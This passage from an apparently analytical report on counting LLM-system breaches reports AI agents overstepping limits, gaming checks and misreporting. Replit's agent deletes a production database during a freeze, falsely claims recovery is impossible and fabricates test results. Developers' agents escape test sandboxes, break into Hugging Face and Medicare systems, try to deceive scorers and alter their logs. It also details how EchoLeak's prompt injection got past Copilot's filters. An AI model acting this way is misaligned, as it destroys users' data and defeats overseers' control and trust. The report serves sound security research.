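4. LiteLLM had required approval for each release from an account locked to one device, but earlier that week it had changed the rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker triggered the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

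The agent platform needed the GitHub token only to propose changes to code. If LiteLLM had given the platform a token that could do nothing else, the forgotten master key would probably have led to a much smaller breach. The two-engineer rule protects against one dishonest or careless engineer, but not against an attacker who holds both engineers' tokens.

The poisoned package was on PyPI for about an hour and 40 minutes. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, written for Microsoft by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), explains that the package hid its code in files that Python runs at startup, so it could steal credentials even if the victim never used LiteLLM after installing it. It looked for the usual cloud passwords and the login files of coding agents such as Codex and Claude, and it tried to read the provider keys in LiteLLM's database.

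Wiz put the number of downloads of the poisoned version at about 49,000, according to The Vanguard USA. Developers and their automated systems download LiteLLM an average of 23 million times a week, counting all versions. At that rate, there would be about 230,000 downloads in the same period, so roughly one in five was of the poisoned version. Most of the others were presumably of a specific older version that the user had requested. The number of victims could be far below 49,000, because a company's build servers may download the same package many times a day. But the figure excludes the poisoned Docker images, ready-made bundles of software that many companies run instead of installing the package.

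In the March attack, customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe, because the image used fixed versions of its components. But in October, the images labelled "latest" and "main-stable" contained the malware for more than two and a half hours. LiteLLM had begun to sign its images after the March attack so that customers could check where they came from, but its own system built, signed and published the malicious release, so a valid signature was no protection. According to Help Net Security, the one visible clue was that the image's build records named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", with a hyphen that the real project's name doesn't have. Customers of the private enterprise version were unaffected.

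Early reports also got the cause wrong. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM suspected that somebody had used a recently patched flaw to enter an internal installation and had found the engineers' tokens in its logs. Two days later, Jensen and Wang attributed the attack to the forgotten master key instead. A researcher classifying the incident on 22 October would probably have listed it under software flaws, but a week later it would have been listed under leaked credentials. Statistics on the causes of breaches depend on many such classifications, which researchers don't always revise.

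The discarded theory had a basis in fact. LiteLLM had seen cases in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, copied a user's GitHub token into a response, which a gateway might then store in its logs. In a separate incident in March 2026, LiteLLM found that one of its own features could write customers' keys into logs in plain text. DeepSeek's exposed database also stored logs. Logs are worth stealing because of the same detail that makes them useful to investigators, and companies often protect them less carefully than the original data.

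### When access to a model is the loot

Within about four and a half hours of the October release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Security companies use the term "LLMjacking" for this kind of attack, in which someone runs AI services at a victim's expense. The victim may get a large bill even without losing any customer records.

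PointGuard AI describes another case from the same week. Attackers stole keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models from OpenCode Console, a service that stores such keys for its users. The theft exposed the keys of about 1.4% of users, some of whom found overnight charges of more than $1,000. These losses are small next to a large theft of personal data, but they are actual harm with a known dollar amount, unlike the DeepSeek and McHire cases. Users can limit such losses by setting a spending cap with the provider.

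Outsiders may also want a model they can't buy. In April 2026, according to PointGuard AI, a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its capabilities. The group used a contractor's credentials and worked out the web address partly from data exposed in a breach at another supplier. The damage from such a breach depends on what the group does with the model, so counting records or victims wouldn't measure it.

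### Prompt injection with and without victims

EchoLeak is probably the best-known prompt injection against a commercial product. Researchers at the security company Aim disclosed it in June 2025. Their target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers an employee's questions from her mail, chats and files. The attack went much like the invented one on the wholesaler, except that it had to get past several defences:

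- Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions. The researchers worded their email as if it were addressed to the human recipient, and the filter let it through.
- Copilot only reads an email when it seems relevant to a question. The researchers wrote about many subjects, so that some later question would probably bring it up.
- Microsoft removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. The researchers used a less common way of writing a link, which the software failed to recognise.
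- The employee's browser fetched images only from approved addresses. The researchers sent the request through one of Microsoft's own services, which was on the approved list and passed the data on.

The employee would not have needed to click anything. The model failed by following a stranger's instructions, but the data could leak only because ordinary software then fetched an image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and nobody has documented a victim.

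This absence of victims is only weak evidence that criminals don't use the method. After a successful injection, an investigator would see an employee's own assistant reading files the employee is allowed to open, then a request for an image. A stolen password tends to leave a login from an unfamiliar place. Still, a criminal who wants a company's data can buy stolen passwords cheaply, while EchoLeak took skilled researchers and stopped working once Microsoft fixed it. That is probably the main reason the public cases involve far more passwords and tokens than injections.

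Researchers have continued to find similar flaws. PointGuard AI lists one in Microsoft 365 Copilot from June 2026 that could have exposed emails and login codes after one click on a link, and another from September that could have copied a ChatGPT user's Gmail data into an attacker's account. In October, a researcher used hidden text in a public code repository to make ChatGPT steal a test secret from a private one, and OpenAI closed his report as out of scope. PointGuard AI mentions no victims in any of the three entries.

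Criminals have tried prompt injection. In June 2026, PointGuard AI recorded a campaign of poisoned software packages, known as Hades, that contained text intended to mislead AI tools that check packages for malware. The packages sought developers' credentials, as the poisoned versions of LiteLLM had done. The injection was meant to get the malware past the AI tools, which did not hold the credentials themselves.

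The clearest case with many victims involved Meta's AI chatbot for account recovery. According to PointGuard AI's entry for 8 June 2026, attackers used the chatbot to take over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts, some of them high-profile. They simply asked it to link their own email addresses to other people's accounts, and it did so without checking who owned the accounts. This gave the attackers access to private messages and personal data.

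Whether this was prompt injection is debatable. The attackers did get the chatbot to follow their instructions, but apparently without having to hide them or override anyone else's. They asked for what a recovery service normally provides, and a human help-desk worker who changed the address for every caller would have made the same mistake. The chatbot was still a confused deputy in David C's sense, and his rule of reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever is writing to it would have prevented the takeovers. Meta could have applied that rule in ordinary software by refusing any change of address until the owner confirmed it, whatever the model requested.

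### What the cases can prove

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a route works. Before 2025, a company could reasonably have wondered whether a chatbot on its website could expose its customer records to thieves who never spoke to it, and Drift settled the question. Cases also give some idea of how far a breach can reach, but the published figures count very different things:

| Case | Largest published figure | What the figure counts | What outsiders did, as far as anyone has shown |
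|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | 1.2% of active Plus subscribers | People whose payment details strangers might have seen | Saw strangers' chat titles; very few saw payment details |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Over 1 million | Log entries | Researchers found the logs and reported them |
| McHire, July 2025 | 64 million | Records within reach | Researchers downloaded five chats with applicants' information |
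| Drift, August 2025 | Over 700 | Organisations that may have lost data | Thieves exported customer data |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 2,500 | Organisations with links to the stolen files | Thieves took secrets |
| Instagram, June 2026 | 20,225 | Accounts, as an upper limit | Attackers took over accounts |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 49,000 | Downloads | Thieves took secrets and tested some within hours |

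McHire is by far the largest of these cases by number, although it may have done almost no harm. The Instagram takeovers rank well below it, even though each one gave an attacker control of a real person's account. Adding up the numbers could therefore mislead readers about whether breaches are becoming more severe, because most of the total would be McHire records that could have been accessed.

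Individual cases are much weaker evidence of how common such breaches are. Wiz examined DeepSeek because the company had suddenly become famous, and nobody knows how many obscure AI companies had left a database open in the same month. The March attack on LiteLLM was discovered because it caused a crash. Two compromises of one gateway within seven months are alarming for its users, but they don't give a rate for gateways in general, since LiteLLM is in the table only because attackers succeeded. To estimate that rate, a researcher would have to choose a group of gateways in advance and follow all of them, including those nobody breached.

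Reporting duties also affect which cases become public. The GDPR covers personal data, so it may not have required a company that lost only its model keys in October to tell anyone. Meanwhile, more researchers and journalists are looking for breaches of AI products than in 2023. If such breaches stayed at 200 a year but the share that became public rose from 2% to 6%, the number of published cases would triple, from 4 to 12. The growing list of well-known cases since 2023 is compatible with a rise in the share made public and with a steep rise in breaches.

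## Data exposed or destroyed by agents with no attacker

An agent can also cause a breach without an attacker, while doing the job its user gave it. When this has happened to customers of AI products, the known damage has been modest, mostly because someone managed to restore the data. But in 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were running for their own purposes got into other organisations' systems. Whether breaches without an attacker seem to be rising depends largely on whether one counts those cases.

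### The Replit deletion

Replit is a service that lets people build software by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent several days trying it. Developers usually keep a production database for the live site and a separate one for development, where mistakes do no harm. According to the reports that Wang and colleagues studied, Lemkin's agent did its development work on a database that it shared with the live site, and it held credentials for production.

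The project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning nobody was supposed to change the live system, and Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. He had already complained of unwanted changes and made-up data, although he still liked the product's ideas and writing at the end of the eighth day, according to Tom's Hardware. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted the production database. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

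When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment", according to SFist (2025). A model can produce an apology like this in response to an angry question whatever the cause, so the reply is poor evidence of why the agent ran the commands. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, which was false. Replit's introductory documentation describes a rollback that undoes database changes, as The Stack pointed out. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, but he tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, according to Vanlightly. The agent also reportedly fabricated test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page.

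Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and apologised, so Lemkin's posts are not the only source for the main facts. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* lists separating databases among the fixes Replit launched, which fits the explanation that the shared database was to blame. Wang and colleagues recreated the incident in an experiment and saw current models repeat the deletion, which also fits that explanation. The article also claims that Lemkin lost weeks of work, but this is hard to reconcile with his nine-day experiment and the restored database.

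The freeze was an instruction that left the agent's credentials working. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that "An agent that cannot delete production data won't", however its instructions are worded. He also advises companies to keep logs that the agent can't alter and to check its work against those logs, never against its own summary.

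### The DataTalks.Club deletion

A few days after Lemkin's posts, Vanlightly came across a similar case in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was trying it out. The best-documented deletion came the next February. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, described it under the name alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

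Grigorev was moving a second website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code's help. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of what it has created. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he put the new site into the same setup as the course platform, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate. He was also working on a new laptop and had left Terraform's list on the old one.

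Without the list, Terraform treated everything as missing and began to rebuild it. Grigorev stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old list to the new laptop, and Claude replaced the current list with it without his noticing. Claude then reported that it couldn't finish deleting the duplicates the way it had been, and that Terraform's "destroy" command would be cleaner. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let Claude run it. But the command deletes everything on the list, which now described the course platform. It erased two and a half years of students' homework and projects, along with the automatic backups.

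Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored the database, including one table of 1.9 million rows, 24 hours after the deletion. He lost a day of service and took on a support contract that adds about 10% to his cloud bill. For most of that day, he thought the older courses might be gone permanently. Without the hidden backup, the same actions by the agent would have done many times more damage.

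Grigorev calls the incident his own fault, and Fortune (2026) also traces it to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. He allowed the command, so the case is close to an ordinary administrator's error. It still seems right to count it as a breach by an agent, because Claude swapped the list and chose the command, and Grigorev had agreed only to deleting duplicates. Headlines can be wrong about whether an agent or a person was at fault. Wang and colleagues mention a report that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

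### Passwords in ten sessions

Agents can expose data as well as delete it. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two cases that the security vendor NordLayer says it observed with its monitoring tool. In the first, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file, which also contained production passwords and credentials for the company's human resources and business intelligence systems. In 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it collected all the settings stored on the computer instead, which exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

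The outside service may have been the one that runs the model. A coding assistant normally sends what it reads to such a service, and the company had presumably accepted that for its source code, though not for its passwords. TechRadar mentions no misuse of the passwords, so under Verizon's definition this might be an exposure rather than a breach. It is also unclear whether to count this as one event or ten. NordLayer, which profits from concern about such leaks, doesn't name the company, and outsiders can't check its account.

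In NordLayer's other case, a company had blocked its assistant's official connector from reading certain internal pages. An employee asked whether a new access token would provide another way to read them, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The security team's restriction failed, but if the employee was entitled to read those pages, nobody read anything without authorisation, so this case probably doesn't belong in the count.

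Agents may also write software that exposes data later. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) describes publicly accessible apps that people had built with AI coding tools, including a hospital's app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Such apps don't have to contain a language model, so they are better treated as ordinary insecure software. AI tools let many more people produce such software, so a count of language model breaches that included it could grow very quickly.

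### Developers' agents in other organisations' systems

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It didn't know who was behind the attack, and it informed the police.

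Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents, which had seemed to be an unknown criminal's, were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced, and they had escaped the test environment. According to OpenAI, they took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database and used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data. Forlini (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data, and on 20 July it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

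METR and Redwood Research examined the event at OpenAI's request and counted about 700 participating agents. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it, and had put much effort into altering the records of their own actions. Such tampering makes it harder to count breaches from logs.

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to audit its own tests. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic had run 141,006 cybersecurity evaluations that should have been cut off from the internet. In a handful of cases, an error gave Claude access, and Claude attacked real organisations as though they were part of the test. It took infrastructure credentials and a database of internal production data from one organisation, and credentials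 from another. Anthropic's review found three breached organisations but missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company disclosed on 9 September, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026).

Three organisations in 141,006 evaluations is about one per 47,000. Few breach counts have a published denominator, but this one probably makes Claude look safer than it was. Most of the evaluations presumably had no internet access, so Claude could not have reached a real organisation in them. Counting only the evaluations with access would be a better measure and would give a much higher rate.

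In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI notified the government only on 10 September, and the public learned of it two weeks later. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had not detected the access. Emails and text messages point to delays and worries within the government too, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

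| Whose agents | Whom they reached | When | When the public learned | What they reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unnamed | January 2026 | 9 September | Real systems outside the test |
| Anthropic | Three unnamed organisations | From April | End of July | Credentials and an internal database |
| OpenAI | Medicare statistics portal | June | 24 September | Files; no patient records, as far as OpenAI found |
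| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) | Internal datasets, credentials and test solutions |

Only the break-in at Hugging Face became public within days, after the company noticed and announced it. The other cases took about three to eight months to become public. Criminals who steal data often reveal the theft by demanding a ransom or offering the data for sale. These agents had no reason to do either, which may help explain why the other break-ins stayed hidden for months.

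Several smaller cases became public in the same weeks. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Between May and July, agents linked to OpenAI also left messages for each other on at least 10 outside websites, and on a German-language wiki they impersonated the moderators. Most of these messages were closer to spam than to a break-in, and anyone may edit a wiki, so of these incidents only the takeover of the German wiki could reasonably be called a breach. Google has disclosed similar incidents, according to Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing 'tens of thousands' of security incidents*.

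All of these incidents are small by the number of people affected. For comparison, Cyprus Mail lists earlier Australian breaches, including one at MediSecure, an electronic prescription service, that exposed data on 12.9 million people and forced the company into administration. A smaller 2026 breach at the energy company Origin still exposed the payment details of about 900,000 customers. The Medicare case received a prime minister's attention because an AI agent was responsible and OpenAI reported it late. Those are good reasons for concern, but they are little evidence of how severe the breach was.

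### Agents that get stuck

OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time to work on it. Of the tasks the agents discussed on their shared channel, 93% came from the hardest 22%. Anthropic's January incident began similarly. The agent had made its task unsolvable by entering a wrong address for its practice target, and because it could not quit, it started looking for other ways to reach the target.

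Milder versions of this appear in the customers' cases. Claude Code turned to the "destroy" command when it couldn't delete the duplicates more narrowly, and NordLayer's assistant collected every setting on the computer when one file was missing. In the earlier model, *q* is the chance that a single task causes a breach with no attacker. If agents mostly cause breaches when they are stuck, *q* will rise as people give them longer and harder tasks, even if the agents do not change. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, makes a similar point in ITPro. He thinks an agent is unlikely to do something criminal in the background of a chat, but that the risk "goes up dramatically" when someone gives it a long, difficult task and walks away.

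Four cases can't establish this, because agents often get stuck, and most of them presumably give up, ask for help or return a bad answer. To estimate how much being stuck raises *q*, a researcher would need to know how often agents got stuck without causing harm.

### The "tens of thousands" of breaches

In November 2026, ITPro wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic might be examining tens of thousands of "security breaches" by agents, but it named no source for the number. The number comes from Mills, who reported on 26 September that the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In these incidents, models had taken steps "that outside evaluators would consider problematic", which is a much broader category than breaches.

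These steps included hijacking websites, escaping from test environments, bypassing guardrails, creating message boards and trying to avoid monitoring. Not all of the attempts succeeded. Some took place in the real world and others in tests where the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm. The number comes from unnamed sources, and neither company appears to have confirmed it.

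A total of that size is plausible, because the companies run at least hundreds of thousands of tests. For comparison, Mills cites a published rate for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of certain runs where it couldn't solve the task any other way. At that rate, it would take about 1.3 million runs to produce 20,000 escape attempts, though other kinds of misbehaviour would add to the total. A company could therefore double its incidents by doubling its testing, even if its models' behaviour didn't change.

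Very few of these incidents are likely to be breaches. A failed attempt to leave a test environment is at most a near miss, and a message board on the developer's own servers doesn't involve anyone else's data. Some of the incidents may well be breaches, since many haven't become public. But nobody has published how many were, so the report can't support ITPro's wording.

### The trend with and without the developers' cases

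The intrusions at Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the organisations that Anthropic's agents entered do belong in a count of breaches of LLM systems, since the agents overstepped and read or took data without authorisation. These cases make a large difference to the total:

| What goes into the count | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working for customers | 2 | 2 |
| The same, plus intrusions and leaks by developers' own agents | 2 | 9 |
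| The same, plus every incident in Mills's report | 2 | Tens of thousands |

The first row counts the deletions by Replit's agent and Gemini CLI in 2025, and the DataTalks.Club and NordLayer password cases in 2026, assuming the NordLayer case happened that year. The second row adds Anthropic's four breaches, the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, and the leaked images. Including Google's disclosures would raise its count further. Both rows include only well-known cases, and most people whose agent deletes a folder never write about it, so customers' agents may have caused more breaches in 2026 than in 2025 even though the first row is flat.

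A company like the wholesaler, assessing the risk of its own assistant, has some reason to set the developers' cases aside. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had reduced safeguards, an assignment to hack and, in some runs, far more computing than OpenAI's customers can buy. According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regard the incident as a one-off for such reasons and expect later disclosures to be less severe, while other executives and safety researchers doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour. The Medicare case is harder to set aside, because the agent was researching public spending, which a customer could easily ask an agent to do. OpenAI has also since released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. Korman suspects that agents inside ordinary companies could be doing unwanted things unnoticed, and notes that OpenAI had all the logs and still didn't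 catch its agents.

Active searching also accounts for much of the jump from 2 to 9. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic "found these hacks because they started looking for them". Anthropic started looking because of the Hugging Face breach, which a victim happened to detect and which led to the discovery of at least three others. OpenAI has since introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues, and it disclosed six more incidents on the same day (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). More reporting will probably raise the count for a while even if the agents improve.

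The agents in the timeline's four cases got in between January and July 2026, but the cases were disclosed between July and September. A chart by disclosure date would therefore show a sudden burst. There may also be earlier cases in logs that nobody has searched.

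## What incident catalogues count

Break-ins like the one at Hugging Face and deletions like Replit's usually end up in a catalogue of AI incidents, and people often cite a catalogue's total as a measure of how dangerous AI has become. One widely quoted total comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. According to RockCyber's *AI Incident and Benchmark Trends* (2026), Stanford University's yearly AI Index survey gives the database's count as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. That is a rise of 55%. Few of those incidents seem to be breaches of LLM systems, and the total also depends on what journalists cover and what people submit.

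### How an event becomes an entry

Suppose a criminal uses an injected email to steal the wholesaler's price list. Several things have to happen before the theft appears in a catalogue:

1. Somebody at the wholesaler discovers it. The assistant did nothing more suspicious than fetch an image, so perhaps nobody does.
2. The wholesaler discloses it. The price list contains no personal data, so the GDPR doesn't oblige the company to tell anyone.
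3. A journalist or researcher writes about it, which is unlikely for a company with 300 employees unless the method is new.
4. A reader submits the article to the catalogue, or the catalogue's software finds it.
5. An editor merges it with other reports of the same theft, so that three articles don't become three incidents.
6. An editor or a program labels it, perhaps as a privacy violation, a security failure or a fraud.

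Some events drop out at each of the first four steps, so the share that reaches the catalogue is the product of the shares that remain after each step. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 such thefts a year. Victims discover half of them and disclose 20% of those, journalists cover 30% of the disclosed thefts, and half of those covered reach the catalogue, which gains 15 entries. If victims disclose 30% the next year and journalists cover 45%, the catalogue gains about 34 entries, even though the number of thefts hasn't changed.

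Merging duplicates also affects the total. Kumar and colleagues began their Agent Incident Registry with 602 candidates and found that 115 duplicated others. Without merging, their catalogue would have been 24% larger. They warn that duplicates can't be used to estimate how many incidents went unreported. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake from how often they catch the same marked fish twice, but that method doesn't work here because the registry's sources overlap and aren't a random sample. A famous incident may appear in nearly all of them and an obscure one in none.

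### The general catalogues

The AIID relies on press reports, so its contents depend on what the press finds interesting. RockCyber notes that the database has too few reports in languages other than English, and that a dip in 2022 came from a limitation in how it collected reports, not from a real decline. The database's editors also revise the counts for past years (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025). These revisions may explain why the 2025 count that TechRound (2026) attributes to the news site Cybernews is 346 instead of 362.

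Cybernews sorted all 346 entries by type. Deepfakes (faked audio, video or images) appeared in 179 and fraud in 132. Since 107 of the frauds used deepfakes, the two types together make up 204 entries. Another 37 concerned violent or unsafe content, such as dangerous advice from chatbots about self-harm. That leaves at least 105 entries for everything else, including copyright disputes and any breaches. In one typical fraud, a woman in Florida lost $15,000 after hearing a fake version of her daughter's voice, but nobody had broken into an LLM system.

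RockCyber also breaks down the 37 incidents that the database added in June 2024. The breakdown has no security category, and the closest one, privacy violations, has 5 incidents. One month is a small sample, but it suggests why the yearly total is a poor guide to breaches. If 10 of the 233 incidents in 2024 were breaches of LLM systems and that number tripled to 30 in 2025, the increase would account for only 20 of the 129 additional incidents. Without those 30 breaches, the total would still have risen by more than 40%.

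MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to relabel the AIID's reports, so it can't independently confirm the AIID's figures. The largest group of incidents falls under "malicious actors", and the vast majority of those are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The tracker also rates the severity of harm, which would help show whether incidents are getting worse, but the model bases its ratings on press reports that vary widely in detail. MIT says its classifier agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but still advises readers to treat any trend as only indicative.

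The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to find events in the news, so nobody has to submit them. By November 2026 it held about 19,300 incidents and hazards. Seventeen entries dated 20 and 21 November illustrate its breadth. Eight are hazards, including American limits on chip exports, Google's plan for computing satellites and a protest on the day of Anthropic's stock-market flotation. Only three are about break-ins. In two of them, attackers used AI agents against ordinary computer systems, and one of those attacks had not been independently verified. The third, the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, happened in June but is dated November, apparently because a government review had brought it back into the news.

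The OECD observes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention. Dividing by total AI news is an attempt to adjust for AI's growth, but it measures what editors publish rather than how much people use AI. More stories about AI companies' finances, for example, would lower the share even if users experienced just as many incidents.

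Security catalogues have a different problem, because they often list flaws alongside breaches. PointGuard AI's tracker gives one line each to two entries from September 2026. The entry dated 30 September covers coding agents that published more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organisations in public code repositories to get around a limitation of their tools. The screenshots showed billing records and unreleased features, among other things. The entry dated 29 September describes a flaw in MCP software that let malicious servers steal credentials.

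The Agent Incident Registry and the records OWASP gathered for its 2026 list of LLM risks focus more closely on breaches of LLM systems than the general catalogues do.

| Catalogue | Size | What an entry can be | How events get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 362 for 2025 (or 346) | Harm or near harm from any kind of AI | People submit reports, mostly from the press |
| MIT tracker | The same incidents | The same, with new labels | A language model labels the AIID's reports |
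| OECD monitor | About 19,273 in total | An incident or a hazard in the news | Software searches the news |
| OWASP's 2026 records | 7,714 | A record from a database of flaws or of AI harm | OWASP collects the records and classifiers sort them |
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 | An event, attack campaign or flaw related to agents | Researchers search 17 kinds of source and check each record |

### The Agent Incident Registry

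Kumar and colleagues drew on sources including lists of software flaws, company announcements, court records, academic work and press reports. They included a record only if they could retrieve a source and quote a sentence from it that established the event, and they set aside 52 leads for failing this test. The 487 records cover disclosures from 2022 to 5 September 2026, so they exclude the Medicare break-in and Anthropic's January incident, which both became public later that September.

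Of the 487 records, 184, or 38%, involved realised harm. It would be easy to read this as the chance that an agent's failure hurts someone, but the share varies enormously with how the event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 (1%) |
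| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 field attacks and safety failures, but in only 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations. This is expected because a researcher who reports a flaw before criminals find it creates a record without a victim, while accidents mostly become public because they hurt somebody, and people rarely report near misses. One of the five exceptions is a study that found 11,908 leaked credentials that still worked, which the affected companies had to replace.

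The overall share therefore depends on how many records of each kind the catalogue holds. In the next table, the numbers of field attacks and safety failures stay fixed, and only the amount researchers publish changes. The same small proportion of researchers' records is assumed to involve harm throughout.

| | Field attacks and safety failures | Disclosures and demonstrations | Total | With harm | Share with harm |
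|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The registry as it is | 202 | 285 | 487 | 184 | 38% |
| Researchers publish less, giving an even mix | 202 | 202 | 404 | 183 | 45% |
| Researchers publish twice as much | 202 | 570 | 772 | 189 | 24% |

With an even mix, the harmful share rises from 38% to about 45%, although agents are no more dangerous than before. If researchers publish twice as much, the catalogue grows by 59% while the harmful share falls to 24%. That would be neither a surge in incidents nor a sign that they are becoming milder. A mixed count still measures how much people are publishing, so Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the project's website, goes a little too far in claiming that counts "mean nothing" once a list mixes the two kinds of record.

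A single prolific researcher can have a large effect on the share of records that involve harm. A generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) took the action in 336 of the records, and 81 of these (24%) involved harm. The largest source, an independent research site called Embrace The Red, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

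The mix of records can also create a false pattern. Among those 336 records, harm occurred in 8% of cases with simple assistants and 54% of cases with fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 records on assistants are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every group had the same mix, and got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. Autonomy may still make systems more harmful, but the registry isn't good evidence that it does.

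The registry includes 44 records on physical systems that don't use generative AI, and all but one of those involved harm, so its 92 safety failures may overstate how much damage agents do without an attacker. Among cases in which a generative system acted, 34 of the 81 harmful records (42%) were safety failures. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of their 72 harmful incidents (86%). Both teams worked carefully and studied much the same subject, so the gap probably comes from where they searched and what they accepted as an agent incident. The share of breaches that have no attacker therefore remains very uncertain.

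Kumar and colleagues built the registry mainly to help people design better tests, and it works well for that. They compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every InjecAgent case involves an instruction injected by an attacker. An agent could therefore pass them all and still delete a production database without being attacked.

The registry is less useful for judging whether breaches are getting worse. So few sources include financial losses that Kumar and colleagues left them out of the analysis. The sources for 390 of the 487 records don't describe how any defences performed. The second person who checked the records could see the first person's labels, so there is no measure of how often two people would independently agree. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which gives them a reason to make agents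 look dangerous, although they warn repeatedly in their paper against reading it that way.

### How many records are breaches

At most about 110 of the registry's 487 records, less than a quarter, are likely to be breaches of LLM systems that caused actual harm, even though the registry deals specifically with agents. This estimate includes 81 records in which a generative system acted and up to 29 in which an AI system was the target. Most of the other harmful records involve physical machines or people who acted on a model's output. The true number of breaches is probably lower than 110, because an agent can do harm without touching anyone's data.

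OWASP describes its list as grounded in "thousands of real-world AI security incidents", but according to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the 7,714 records behind it came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harm. Vulnerability databases list flaws rather than breaches, and ReversingLabs doesn't say how many records came from each source, so actual breaches could make up most of the records or very few.

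A similar public dataset suggests that the number may be low. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* held 7,725 "real-world and research incidents" in June 2026. According to its documentation, *genai incidents*, the dataset accepts four kinds of entry: actual exploitation or misuse, published flaws such as CVEs, researchers' demonstrations, and reproducible findings from security tests. Only the first kind requires that anything happened outside a test. The dataset is nearly the same size as OWASP's collection, which could be a coincidence or could mean that the two share data.

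Even AI vulnerabilities are hard to count consistently, because the field has no broadly accepted definition of one. For that reason, AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, has stopped adding new ones for now and stores every new submission as a "report".

### OWASP's vote and its incident data

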